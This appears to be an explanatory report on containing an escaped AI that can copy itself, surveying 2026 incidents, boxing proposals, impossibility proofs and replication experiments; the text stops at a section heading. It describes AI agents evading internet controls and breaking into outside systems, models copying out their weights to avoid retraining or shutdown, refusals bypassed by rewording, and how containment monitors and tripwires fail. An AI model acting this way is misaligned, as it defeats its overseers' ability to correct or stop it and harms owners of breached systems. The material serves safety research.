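# Containing an escaped AI that can copy itself

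## What it means for an AI to escape and copy itself

An escaped AI is one running on hardware that neither its developer nor any authorised operator controls. In tests, some AI systems can now install working copies of themselves on other computers. If an escaped system could do this, switching off the machine where it was first found would not stop it. Whether anyone could stop every copy depends largely on how quickly the copies multiply, how long they run before anyone notices, and how quickly someone can find and remove them.

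Researchers call an AI's ability to escape and copy itself autonomous replication and adaptation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a system's ability "to create or maintain copies or variants of itself". The report lists it, along with deception, among the capabilities that could lead to loss of control, in which human oversight no longer constrains an AI system well enough to prevent serious harm. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether US authorities could cut off a rogue system's electricity, distinguishes loss of control from misuse by a person and from ordinary system failure. In those two cases the system has an owner whom a government can order to act, but an escaped AI may not. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, describes the end state as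 a "self-sustaining population" that runs without anyone's authorisation and that no single party has the authority to shut down everywhere.

### What a running AI consists of

Part of a running AI is a set of files that can be copied over a network like any other data. The files hold the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and the serving software, which loads the weights and turns requests into answers. They also hold the programs and written instructions that make the model act as an agent, pursuing a task over many steps and operating other software along the way. The destination must have chips with enough memory, electricity to run them, and a network connection. Without the connection, a copy could still compute, but it could not earn money, receive orders or reach another machine.

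Whether an agent can copy its own weights depends on where they are stored. An agent built on a closed model such as Claude or GPT sends requests to the developer's servers and gets text back, so the weights never reach the machine the agent is working on. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested such agents at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Because the agents could not copy their own weights, the researchers had them install copies of Qwen, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights and its release cannot be recalled. The agents in those runs were therefore copying a different model from the one they ran on.

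Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, mainly because training has to process an enormous amount of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight (a number the model learns) for every token, or word fragment, in the training data. A model with 27 billion weights trained on ten trillion tokens would need roughly 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. A single A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, manages perhaps 10¹⁴ a second in practice and would take about 500 years, so developers spread the job over thousands of chips. The finished model's weights, at two bytes each, take up about 54 gigabytes. They fit in the memory of one 80-gigabyte A100, and Air and colleagues ran a Qwen model of this size on one. Larger models need several chips to run, but still far fewer than training requires. Colgan and colleagues conclude that far more places can run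 a given system than could have trained it, and that those places are smaller and harder for searchers to spot.

A model that can run slowly needs even less hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe experiments at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which they split a 26-billion-parameter model across fifteen cheap Android TV boxes. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take more than twenty minutes. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a one-billion-parameter model, a file of 768 megabytes, on a small home computer and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. Almost any computer can run some model, but a model good enough to spread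 on its own needs more computing power.

### Four events that go by the name of escape

Press reports and technical papers use "escape" for at least four different events, and each leaves a pursuer with a different job.

In the mildest case, an agent acts outside its permitted environment while the model keeps running on its developer's chips. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during security exercises. In each, a single instance was pursuing the task it had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. *What We Knew Would Happen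 Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ranks the OpenAI case, three of the Anthropic incidents and another at the UK AI Security Institute at Level 2 on a loss-of-control scale from 0 to 5. It found no sign that the agents had any goal broader than finishing their tasks. These cases were serious, but the developer or tester could end them by stopping its own runs.

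That option weakens once a person or an AI copies the weights out. Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. So far, AI systems have tried to copy out their own weights only in tests. Air and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading models sometimes tried it when told that they would be replaced. Copying out the weights makes no difference for open-weight models, since their weights are already public. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent skipped the transfer from its own machine and downloaded the weights from Hugging Face without being prompted to. A stolen file on a disk does nothing until it is run, but it draws no power and creates no network traffic, and any person or AI with a suitable machine can start it later.

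An AI counts as escaped once a copy of it is running independently. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of tests that divides the ability to replicate into four parts: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there for long periods. In tests, researchers have shown AIs copying themselves and starting the copies, but they have shown much less about persistence. Air and colleagues shut their experiment down while the last replica was still working, so nobody knows how long it would have lasted against an owner who wanted the machine back. IST's account of the 2026 incidents includes no case of a model's copy running on someone else's hardware.

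When copies produce further copies, shutting down one machine is no longer enough. As Air and colleagues put it, "Every copy must be disabled". Copies have made further copies only in tests. In Air and colleagues' test, replicas continued the process through a chain of three machines without human help, but the researchers had prepared those machines with known weaknesses and no defenders. Zhou and Freeman reported spread across a group of simulated Android devices, but the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection of Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, that the experiments therefore showed no self-replication. He is right if a copy means a complete working instance, since the devices did not hold one, and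 switching off the server would have stopped the spread. Zhou and Freeman themselves wrote that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They expect small models to reach the necessary level by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they examined pointed in opposite directions. Their review covers models released up to mid-2025 and so leaves out the Palisade chain, which makes the grade too low for what current models can do. They also warn that tests in artificial settings may not predict behaviour in the real world, and this applies equally to the newer work. For the most dangerous abilities, they add, a realistic test may be something no responsible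 researcher could run.

The tests also measure only whether an AI can replicate, not whether it is inclined to. Air and colleagues told their agents to replicate. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using AI agents than about an AI acting on its own. Who released the AI matters only somewhat for the pursuit. A copy released by a criminal spreads over the same machines as one that escaped by itself, but the criminal can pay its bills and restart it after a shutdown.

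### The pursuer and the head start

The pursuer is whoever tries to find and stop the copies: the developer, a cloud company, a state, a coalition of these, or another AI working for them. A developer can stop whatever runs on its own servers, a cloud company can close a customer's account, and a state can compel both within its borders. Even together, these powers don't cover every machine a copy might run on.

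An escaped AI's head start over its pursuers comes in three forms. The simplest is the time between the first uncontrolled copy and the start of effective removal. This is longer than the detection delay because, after discovering the escape, responders still have to find the copies and get the access or legal authority to remove them. In a hypothetical scenario from *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control, several external copies are already running by the time researchers notice strange resource use and move to isolate the system.

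A delay in removing an escaped AI matters much more if the AI can copy itself, because the number of copies grows over time. Zhou and Freeman think a replicator on household devices might take days to double in number. If it doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become about a thousand after thirty days.

An escaped AI can gain a head start in capability or resources without copying itself, because a single instance can collect money, passwords, access to other people's systems and knowledge of its pursuer's methods. In one of the incidents that Anthropic describes, Claude Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. It found none and used a free email provider instead. A thousand copies on TV boxes could well have less capability or fewer resources than one copy in a data centre with a paid-up account.

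### What the pursuit is for

Removing every copy is the hardest goal. If one surviving copy can rebuild the population, removing 99 per cent of them only delays its recovery. The pursuer also has to know that none remain, and a dormant file is hard to detect. If the model is open-weight, even removing every escaped copy may not be permanent, because anyone can download the weights and start again.

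A pursuer may settle for keeping the population small, which means removing copies at least as fast as new ones appear, perhaps indefinitely. Or the pursuer can focus on limiting harm by protecting hospitals, banks and power companies and going after the copies that do damage, leaving idle ones for later. This takes fewer resources, but the pursuer has to tell harmless copies from those waiting to do damage.

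A 2025 classification by Charlotte Stix and co-workers, which Uuk and colleagues summarise, helps to distinguish these aims. It sorts cases by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the consequences. Cases low on both are called "deviation", those with high severity but low persistence are "bounded" loss of control, and those high on both are "strict" loss of control. Efforts to remove every copy address persistence, and efforts to limit harm address severity. The classification has no name for low severity with high persistence, which is probably how a slow population on household devices would look at first. Whether a government should spend heavily to wipe out copies that do little damage today depends on whether it expects them to improve.

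### Two opening positions

Many people's first response is that an AI depends on hardware that people own and can switch off. US President Donald Trump put it briefly in remarks quoted in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, saying we "always have something to stop them". A better version of the argument is that every copy runs on a chip that somebody owns, and somebody pays for its power and connection. The most capable models need chips that are mostly in data centres whose operators can be identified and located. Copies that avoid those data centres have to run on weak machines, and Anthropic itself expects such replicators to spread slowly, according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). The people pursuing the copies also start with nearly all the world's computing power and AI systems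 of their own. The reply in the Axios piece is that strong systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". This is true, but people who know where all those computers are can still shut them down.

*Can we just pull the plug?*, an online text that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the opposing case. It argues that the companies running AI in their data centres are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue, and that when models planned to steal their own weights in tests, companies found reasons to dismiss each incident. It also argues that a system smarter than its operators would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it could get out. By the time anyone noticed, it might be running in a rogue state's data centre or as smaller, more efficient copies on stolen computers, and shutting down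 the original machines would not stop it.

The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Once OpenAI understood what its agents had done, it quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. However, that model was internal and earned no revenue, so the claim that companies will protect their revenue remains untested. The pessimists have a stronger case on detection. Anthropic discovered a January incident only through a search of old transcripts that began in August, even though Claude had not tried to conceal what it did. A system that did try to hide would presumably be harder to find. But much of the pessimistic argument's force comes from assuming a level of foresight that no one has yet observed in an AI system.

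Both sides accept that an AI needs physical machines. They disagree about whether the owners will find out which machines it is running on, and act, before the copies have moved on. Colgan and colleagues, who treat cutting the electricity as the last of six escalating measures, write that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if a system can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue a shutdown order.

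## Proposals to confine an AI before it escapes

AI boxing, also called containment or confinement, means running an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through a few narrow channels that people monitor. If this works, there are no escaped copies to find. A boxed system might have no internet connection, no control over machinery, and no output except text that an operator reads.

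The channels that make an AI useful are also the ones it could misuse. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought a system that leaked nothing would be "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI that may only answer yes or no to a handful of questions is safer than one that holds conversations, but much less useful. An AI that can converse may also talk its keepers into releasing it. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, recounts five experiments from 2002 in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and argued by text with people playing its gatekeepers. In three of the five, the gatekeeper let him out.

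### Boxes for testing

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) calls for a confined environment for testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks. Developers have to test such a system to learn whether it is dangerous, but the test itself may be dangerous. A system that knows it is being tested may try to pass even if it is unsafe, or try to copy itself to other computers.

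"The AGI Containment Problem" (2016) sets six requirements for a container. It must block every input and output that the developers did not intend, and prevent the system from altering the logs of its own activity. It needs tripwires, automatic checks that stop the run when something looks wrong, which the system cannot remove or study in detail. Researchers must be able to repeat a run exactly, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and keep simultaneous tests from communicating. Disconnecting the computer from the internet helps with the first requirement but does not protect the logs or the hardware. No software available at the time met all six.

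Because any single barrier may have flaws, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy proposed several layers of different kinds, with alarms in the outer ones. A system that broke through an inner layer would set off an alarm, and the developers could shut it down before it got any further. For their follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), they searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major isolation product they looked at had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years.

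The guidelines also sort containment by how much it hinders development. Light containment is about as much trouble as installing a software library, medium containment noticeably slows the work, and heavy containment severely limits what the system can do. Babcock and colleagues expected that developers in a race would reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. They also worried that developers would ignore or switch off tripwires that gave too many false alarms. They wrote that "containment is not a long-term solution for AI safety" and wanted to use it only until developers could build systems that did not need it.

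### Turchin's four levels

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) collects more than fifty confinement measures and arranges them in four levels, modeled on the safety measures of a nuclear power plant. A reactor's physical design limits the chain reaction. If the reaction speeds up anyway, detectors trigger emergency rods that stop it. A concrete building holds in most of what leaks, and an exclusion zone and iodine tablets protect the population outside. For an AI, the first level is a design that fails harmlessly, the second is monitoring with automatic shutdown, the third is the box that confines the AI, and the fourth is remote measures against an AI that has already escaped.

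Turchin relies most on monitoring to catch the "treacherous turn", philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the moment when a system begins to work against its owners. A system cannot start hiding its thoughts until it has decided to, so an observer might briefly be able to see that decision. The window could be as short as a millisecond, and it helps only if someone can read the system's reasoning, which Turchin acknowledged was not possible with most neural networks of the time. Turchin has much less confidence in the box, giving it perhaps a 10 per cent chance of stopping a hostile AI.

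Combining many weak measures can make escape unlikely if the measures fail independently. For example, if thirty measures each fail 90 per cent of the time, the chance that all thirty fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. But an AI clever enough to defeat one measure is more likely to defeat the next, an objection Turchin credits to Yudkowsky. If there is a one-in-five chance that the AI can beat every measure on the list, confinement fails at least 20 per cent of the time, however many measures of the same kind the developer adds. Turchin concludes that the scheme might hold an AI of roughly human level but not a superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any person.

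Even a good box will fail if people use it often enough, so Turchin would ration the use of a powerful system. If each question carries a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, a thousand questions carry about a 10 per cent risk. A million questions would make catastrophe almost certain, and commercial models answer far more than that every day. Rationing suits a laboratory that consults one powerful system occasionally, but not a company selling agents that act on the outside world.

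### The argument that containment is incomputable

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that total containment is impossible in principle. Their proof is based on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program. If one existed, somebody could write a program that applied the procedure to its own code and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted.

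Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping an AI's program from acting when it would harm humans and letting it act otherwise. This requires a checker that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether running the program would harm humans. They show that such a checker cannot exist:

1. Take any program T and any input I, and ask whether T halts on I.
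2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation. If that run finishes, HaltHarm then carries out an action known to harm humans.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly when T halts on I. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful action.
4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. If it answers "harmful", T halts, and if it answers "harmless", T does not.

The checker would thus solve the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible. To apply this to AI, they assume that a superintelligence can run any program and can receive any input from the world. The checker would then have to handle every case, including those it cannot decide.

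### What the proof leaves possible

The proof is valid, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no single procedure can be right about every program, but a developer needs to confine only one system. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. This second reply is weaker for today's agents, which routinely write and run new code.

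Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, show that the problem becomes solvable for systems that always stop. If such a system is a neural network with a fixed input length, a checker can in principle try every input. This is impossible in practice, because an input of only 300 bits, about 38 characters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. They therefore suggest a filter that judges each output as it appears and replaces any bad one with something harmless. An agent, which runs a model in a loop, also needs a limit on the number of steps. The filter still needs a definition of harm precise enough for a program to apply, and they consider producing one the main difficulty.

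A developer can also accept a checker that errs only by blocking harmless programs. For example, a gatekeeper could block every program it cannot prove harmless within an hour. It would always give an answer, and if its proofs were sound it would never let a harmful program through. It would block HaltHarm unless it could prove that T runs for ever. It would also block many harmless programs, and an extremely strict version would block everything. The theorem allows such a gatekeeper, but it implies that any gatekeeper that never lets a harmful program through must sometimes block a harmless one, so the developer gives up some usefulness for safety.

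A guard does not always have to predict what a program will do. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed monitors that watch a program run and stop it when it is about to take a forbidden step. Such a monitor could let HaltHarm run T for any length of time and step in only at the harmful action. This works for rules that a program breaks at an identifiable moment, such as "send no messages after reading this file". A monitor cannot exactly enforce a rule against leaking information, because whether a message gives away a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. The monitor has to enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages, and so blocks some harmless ones.

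A monitor can enforce a rule meant to stop an AI from copying itself out, such as "No large file leaves this network without approval", without understanding the AI. But the monitor has to cover every channel and work as designed, and the security flaws that Babcock and colleagues found are a reason to doubt that it always will.

Fox also disputes Alfonseca and colleagues' use of Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result that covers what a program computes but not how it computes it. A program can leak a secret through its inner workings even if its final output is clean, so Fox argues that the theorem does not settle whether containment is decidable, though Fox still expects that it is not. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might bring the error rate as low as one likes, though never to zero. The developer then has to work out how low the rate can get in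 practice and what that would take.

The newest version of the impossibility argument concerns systems that modify themselves. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next self-modification. Melo and colleagues propose checking one finite machine, but that check does not cover whatever the machine turns into. The operators of a boxed system can pause it after each change and retest it before it resumes, which takes time, but nobody can pause an escaped system this way. An exact copy of the weights is still the model that its developer tested, but once the copy has altered itself, the old test results may be a poor guide to what it will do.

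### After the box fails

Most of this work does not cover what to do after an AI escapes. Alfonseca and colleagues model control as a decision to allow or disable a program before it runs, so their model has no later stage at which anyone could act. Gumbau Mezquita's survey of practical methods covers only restrictions on a system still under its operators' control. Babcock and colleagues warn that many scenarios "do not allow second chances". Their guidelines discuss "graceful degradation", by which they mean that the remaining layers hold when one fails. They hope that developers will be able to assess the consequences of a breach, but they give no method for dealing with one.

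Planning only for confinement is reasonable if the escaped system is a superintelligence that nobody could catch. But it leaves a serious gap for weaker systems that pursuers might well catch, such as the slow replicators on household devices that Zhou and Freeman describe.

Turchin goes further, but spends only about two pages on the outermost level. Those pages begin by noting that the nuclear comparison fails because contamination weakens with distance and time, while an escaped AI can grow as it gains resources. The simplest proposal is to have antivirus software look for the AI's files. This could find unaltered copies on machines whose owners run the software. But if the model is open-weight, many people legitimately have the same files on their machines, and a file scan cannot distinguish those from escaped copies.

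A more ambitious proposal is to build a hidden off-switch into the AI that stops it when it reads a particular string of text. Pursuers could post the string all over the internet to stop copies they had never located. No other proposal on Turchin's list offers such a direct way to stop unlocated copies, but the developer has to install the switch before the escape and keep it secret, and it works only while the copies keep the part that contains it. It also would not have worked in the Palisade tests in which agents built on closed models installed copies of Qwen, because those copies would not have contained a switch built into the agent's own model.

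Turchin also suggests planting data that would give the AI its maximum reward, so that it had no reason to continue, or logical paradoxes that would stall its reasoning. Both ideas depend on the AI working differently from current language models. Developers train these models with reward signals, but the finished model does not normally use one as it runs. A model given a paradox can write an answer and continue.

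The last resort is to start a second AI with more resources and the sole goal of stopping the first. Turchin thinks the second AI would have little chance of catching up unless it had more resources or the first AI's improvement slowed. He also warns that this could lead to a war between AIs. Another suggestion, "inverse containment", treats the whole outside world as the box, with monitoring for unusual network activity and switches to turn off segments of the internet. Of these proposals, it is the closest to the emergency frameworks that governments and companies have since begun to discuss. Turchin does not estimate how fast any of these measures would find copies or how many they would miss, so there is no way to tell whether they could outpace a doubling population of copies.

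### How confinement helps a later pursuit

A box that eventually fails can still help the pursuers by delaying the escape, though the delay helps little unless they use it to prepare. Turchin points out that a box may make its owners overconfident, so that they run riskier experiments.

Confinement can also limit what gets out. Turchin suggests making the AI's files very large compared with the capacity of its network connection. A petabyte, or a million gigabytes, would take about three months to send over a line carrying one gigabit per second. The 54-gigabyte model that Air and colleagues used would take about seven minutes over the same line, but a developer could extend that to five days by slowing the line to one megabit per second. Developers can also keep passwords, money and details of their own defences away from the system, so that an escaped copy starts with fewer resources.

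Early warning probably helps the most. A tripwire in an inner layer can go off before any copy exists outside, which leaves the AI no head start. Even a late alarm helps. If the number of copies doubles every three days, pursuers who begin effective removal six days after the first copy escapes face only four. Logs that the AI could not alter would record what left and when. If researchers can repeat the run exactly, they can study how the system behaved while others look for the copies.

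These benefits depend on somebody paying attention. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed in the company's own transcripts for months. The AI also has to be confined, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without confinement.

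## How fast AI systems can copy themselves

To copy itself to another machine, an AI has to find a computer with suitable chips, gain access to it, move the weights and software there, and start the model and its agent program. The new copy can then repeat the process. The generation time is the time one copy needs to produce another working copy. It was about an hour or less in a test at Palisade Research, but the researchers had picked the target machines and left them undefended. In another test, an AI that had to move through a network of 33 machines took about five days to reach half of them.

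An attempt to copy itself fails if any step fails, so the success rates of the steps multiply. An AI that completes each of the four steps 80 per cent of the time will produce a copy in about 41 per cent of its attempts (0.8⁴). But it can usually try again. If one attempt in three succeeds, a copy takes three attempts on average, so failures that nobody notices slow the spread but don't stop it.

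### The Palisade experiment

The Palisade test, which Air and colleagues published in May 2026, covered every step except finding the target machine. In each run, the agent operated in one of two isolated environments on a server with data-centre chips. The other held a small web application with one deliberate flaw. The prompt identified the target and included instructions to break in, find login details, and set up a working model with its own agent program. No one intervened after that. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

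Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on ten models. The four open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. The three Claude and three GPT models installed the Qwen model with 122 billion weights instead of copies of themselves. The table shows how far the Qwen and Claude models got against the first target, excluding runs where the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Took control of the machine | Moved the weights | Working copy | Success rate |
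|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 | 81% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 produced no working copy in 132 runs between them, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36, or 33 per cent.

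Opus 4.6 was released only nine months after Opus 4, and the gap between their results is far too large to be chance. Smaller differences are less reliable. With 48 runs, the true rate for Qwen3.6-27B could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 47 per cent, so its tie with GPT-5.4 is only approximate.

Counting refusals as failures lowers some success rates a lot. Qwen3.5-122B's rate would fall from 19 to 7 per cent, because it refused in 77 of 124 runs. But the refusals were inconsistent, and rewording the task could get around them. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model not to refuse.

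Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. In the longest demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single prompt on a cloud machine in Canada and copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made a third in India. Each break-in used a different security flaw. The three replications took 2 hours 41 minutes in total, or about 54 minutes each.

One completed chain shows how fast copying can go, but not how often it succeeds. In a more controlled version with Qwen3.5-122B, copies succeeded in 9 per cent of 114 runs at the second hop and 6 per cent of 94 at the third, again leaving out refusals. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, a model that succeeds one time in three needs 1.5 to 3 hours on average for each new copy, and one that succeeds 6 per cent of the time needs roughly 8 to 17 hours.

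### Which step fails most often

Breaking in was the most reliable step. Across the seven models in the table, 60 of 260 runs (23 per cent) failed to take control of the target. Of the 200 that succeeded, 85 (about 43 per cent) failed to move the weights, and of the 115 that moved them, 49 (about 43 per cent) failed to start a copy that answered.

The models tended to fail at different stages. Opus 4 broke in every time but usually failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 usually moved them but could rarely get the copy to respond. Most of Qwen3.6-27B's runs failed while it was looking for login details. When the Qwen models failed during copying, it was usually because the agent had run out of working memory for text or a file transfer had timed out. Better agent software could probably prevent many of these failures without any improvement in the model.

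However, the break-in was easy by design. Each target had one simple flaw and kept login details where the agent could find them, which real web applications rarely do. There were no firewalls or intrusion alarms. The agent also didn't have to search for a machine, which Air and colleagues think would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips, and the AI would have to find one it could break into.

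### Spreading through a whole network

A Toronto-led group came closer to testing the search in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). They released an AI-driven program into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. The program used an open-weight model that fits on one A100 GPU. In 15 seven-day trials, it took control of 23 machines on average and installed itself on 20, or 62 per cent of the network.

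This was much slower than the Palisade chain because the program made hundreds of requests to its model for each target, to examine the machine and plan an attack. It took control in only 44 per cent of its attempts, and most failures were due to faulty code it had written. But the copies shared what they learned, and when one failed against a difficult machine, another tried again. Once in control, the program installed itself 88 per cent of the time using tools the researchers had built for that step, which supports the idea that better software would fix many of the copying failures at Palisade.

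Most of the 20 installations were not complete copies. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have chips that could run the model, and agents on the others sent their requests to machines that were running it. The network had no single point of failure, as Guan and colleagues stress, but cutting off every machine that ran the model would have stopped all the agents that depended on it.

In the main trials, even the five machines used a shared pool of chips, so the five-day figure measures how fast the agent program spread and excludes the time needed to set up the model again. The researchers warn that this may make their times optimistic. In 32 separate attempts on machines with their own chips, the program installed both the model and the agent 69 per cent of the time. As in Palisade's tests, nobody was defending the network, and every machine had at least one planted flaw.

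Experiments from October 2026 suggest that cheap hardware is less of an obstacle than it was. Zhou and Freeman found that a model with nine billion weights could get a model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion weights could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they combined them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, though Reuters notes that the researchers had removed some security steps from these tests. The number of copies would still take days to double, compared with under an hour for each hop between data-centre machines.

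### Why earlier tests seemed to disagree

Uuk and colleagues based their "speculative" grade for the evidence on two studies from early 2025 that appear to contradict each other. In one of them, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models at Fudan University in ten trials each. Eleven copied themselves at least once. The two best succeeded in seven of ten trials, and a model with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in three.

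The researchers gave each agent access to the second machine, so it did not have to break in. But it had to work out how to move its files, install missing software and start the copy, within two hours if the model was large or 40 minutes if it was small.

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* gave a more cautious picture. It tests the parts of replication separately, in 20 families of tasks. The best model of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed in 15 of the families, and in nine when it faced only the hardest versions. A model passed if it had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten tries, a generous standard that a model can meet by succeeding on 7 per cent of single tries. The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but they struggled to set up copies that would last, and all of them failed a test in which they had to fool an identity check.

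The two studies mostly measured different things. Pan and colleagues supplied the machine and ended the test once the copy responded. RepliBench also tested whether a model could pay for a machine, get weights past security measures and keep control of the machine. A model that can copy files and start a program may not be able to do any of these things.

The details of a test can matter as much as the model. In the Fudan trials, a 2024 Qwen model with 32 billion weights copied itself seven times out of ten. At Palisade, the more advanced Opus 4 broke in on all 36 runs but made only two copies. It was installing a much larger model with different agent software. A success rate from one laboratory is therefore a poor guide to what the same model would do elsewhere, and comparisons within one test are more reliable.

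AISI ran 11 of Black and colleagues' tasks on successive models. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI still thought them unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Since then, in Palisade's tests, Opus 4.6 has installed a working copy after 29 of its 35 break-ins, so installation is no longer much of a barrier for the strongest models. Nobody has shown comparable progress in keeping the copies running.

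### Whether an AI copies itself without being told to

These success rates measure only ability, because the researchers asked for the copying in every test. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure models' inclination to copy themselves without being asked. They put 21 models in charge of their own service on a cluster, a group of machines whose software starts and stops copies of a program on request.

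In one task, the agent had to keep its service healthy as demand rose. The instructions did not mention copying, though adding copies is the usual way to handle rising demand. Both models completed the task every time, but Qwen2.5-72B made more copies than it needed in all ten trials, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

In another task, an automated process shut down copies of the service while the agent tried to keep it available. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the results for all 21 models. This time, Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in nine of ten trials. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash made 90 copies in ten trials. Only seven of the models ever tried what would have worked, which was to set up a separate service that the automated process would leave alone.

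Zhang and colleagues conclude that pressure to survive may override a model's safety training. A simpler explanation is that the agents were following their instructions to keep the service running without interruption. They also had permission to start copies on the cluster.

A further test gives the stronger claim little support. When the researchers forbade the use of cluster resources, OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in two trials out of ten, compared with nine without the ban. When they added a threat of shutdown, it did so in three. One extra trial is too few to show that the threat made a difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself under the ban. The paper reports that the Claude models in general did the same, but its table shows Claude Sonnet 4 still copying itself in every trial.

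Pan and colleagues report one case that comes closer to an escape. An agent read a notice that its system would be shut down permanently and replaced because it might replicate itself. It had been instructed to keep the system running through the upgrade, and it copied itself to another machine without being told to, though it may have got the idea from the notice. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents that said it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations.

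How a model thinks of itself may also affect its willingness to copy itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) asked models whether they approved of making a copy that brought no benefit to the task. Unmodified models approved of copying their own deployment 15 per cent of the time. A version that regarded itself as its weights approved 53 per cent of the time, though nobody had given it a goal about replication. These were stated preferences, and a model that approves of a copy may never try to make one.

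The evidence so far suggests that current models copy themselves mainly when their task calls for it. This offers limited reassurance, because a person can give them such a task. In the Palisade chain, each copy passed the original prompt to the next, so one instruction at the start was enough to keep the chain going.

### Renting machines instead of breaking in

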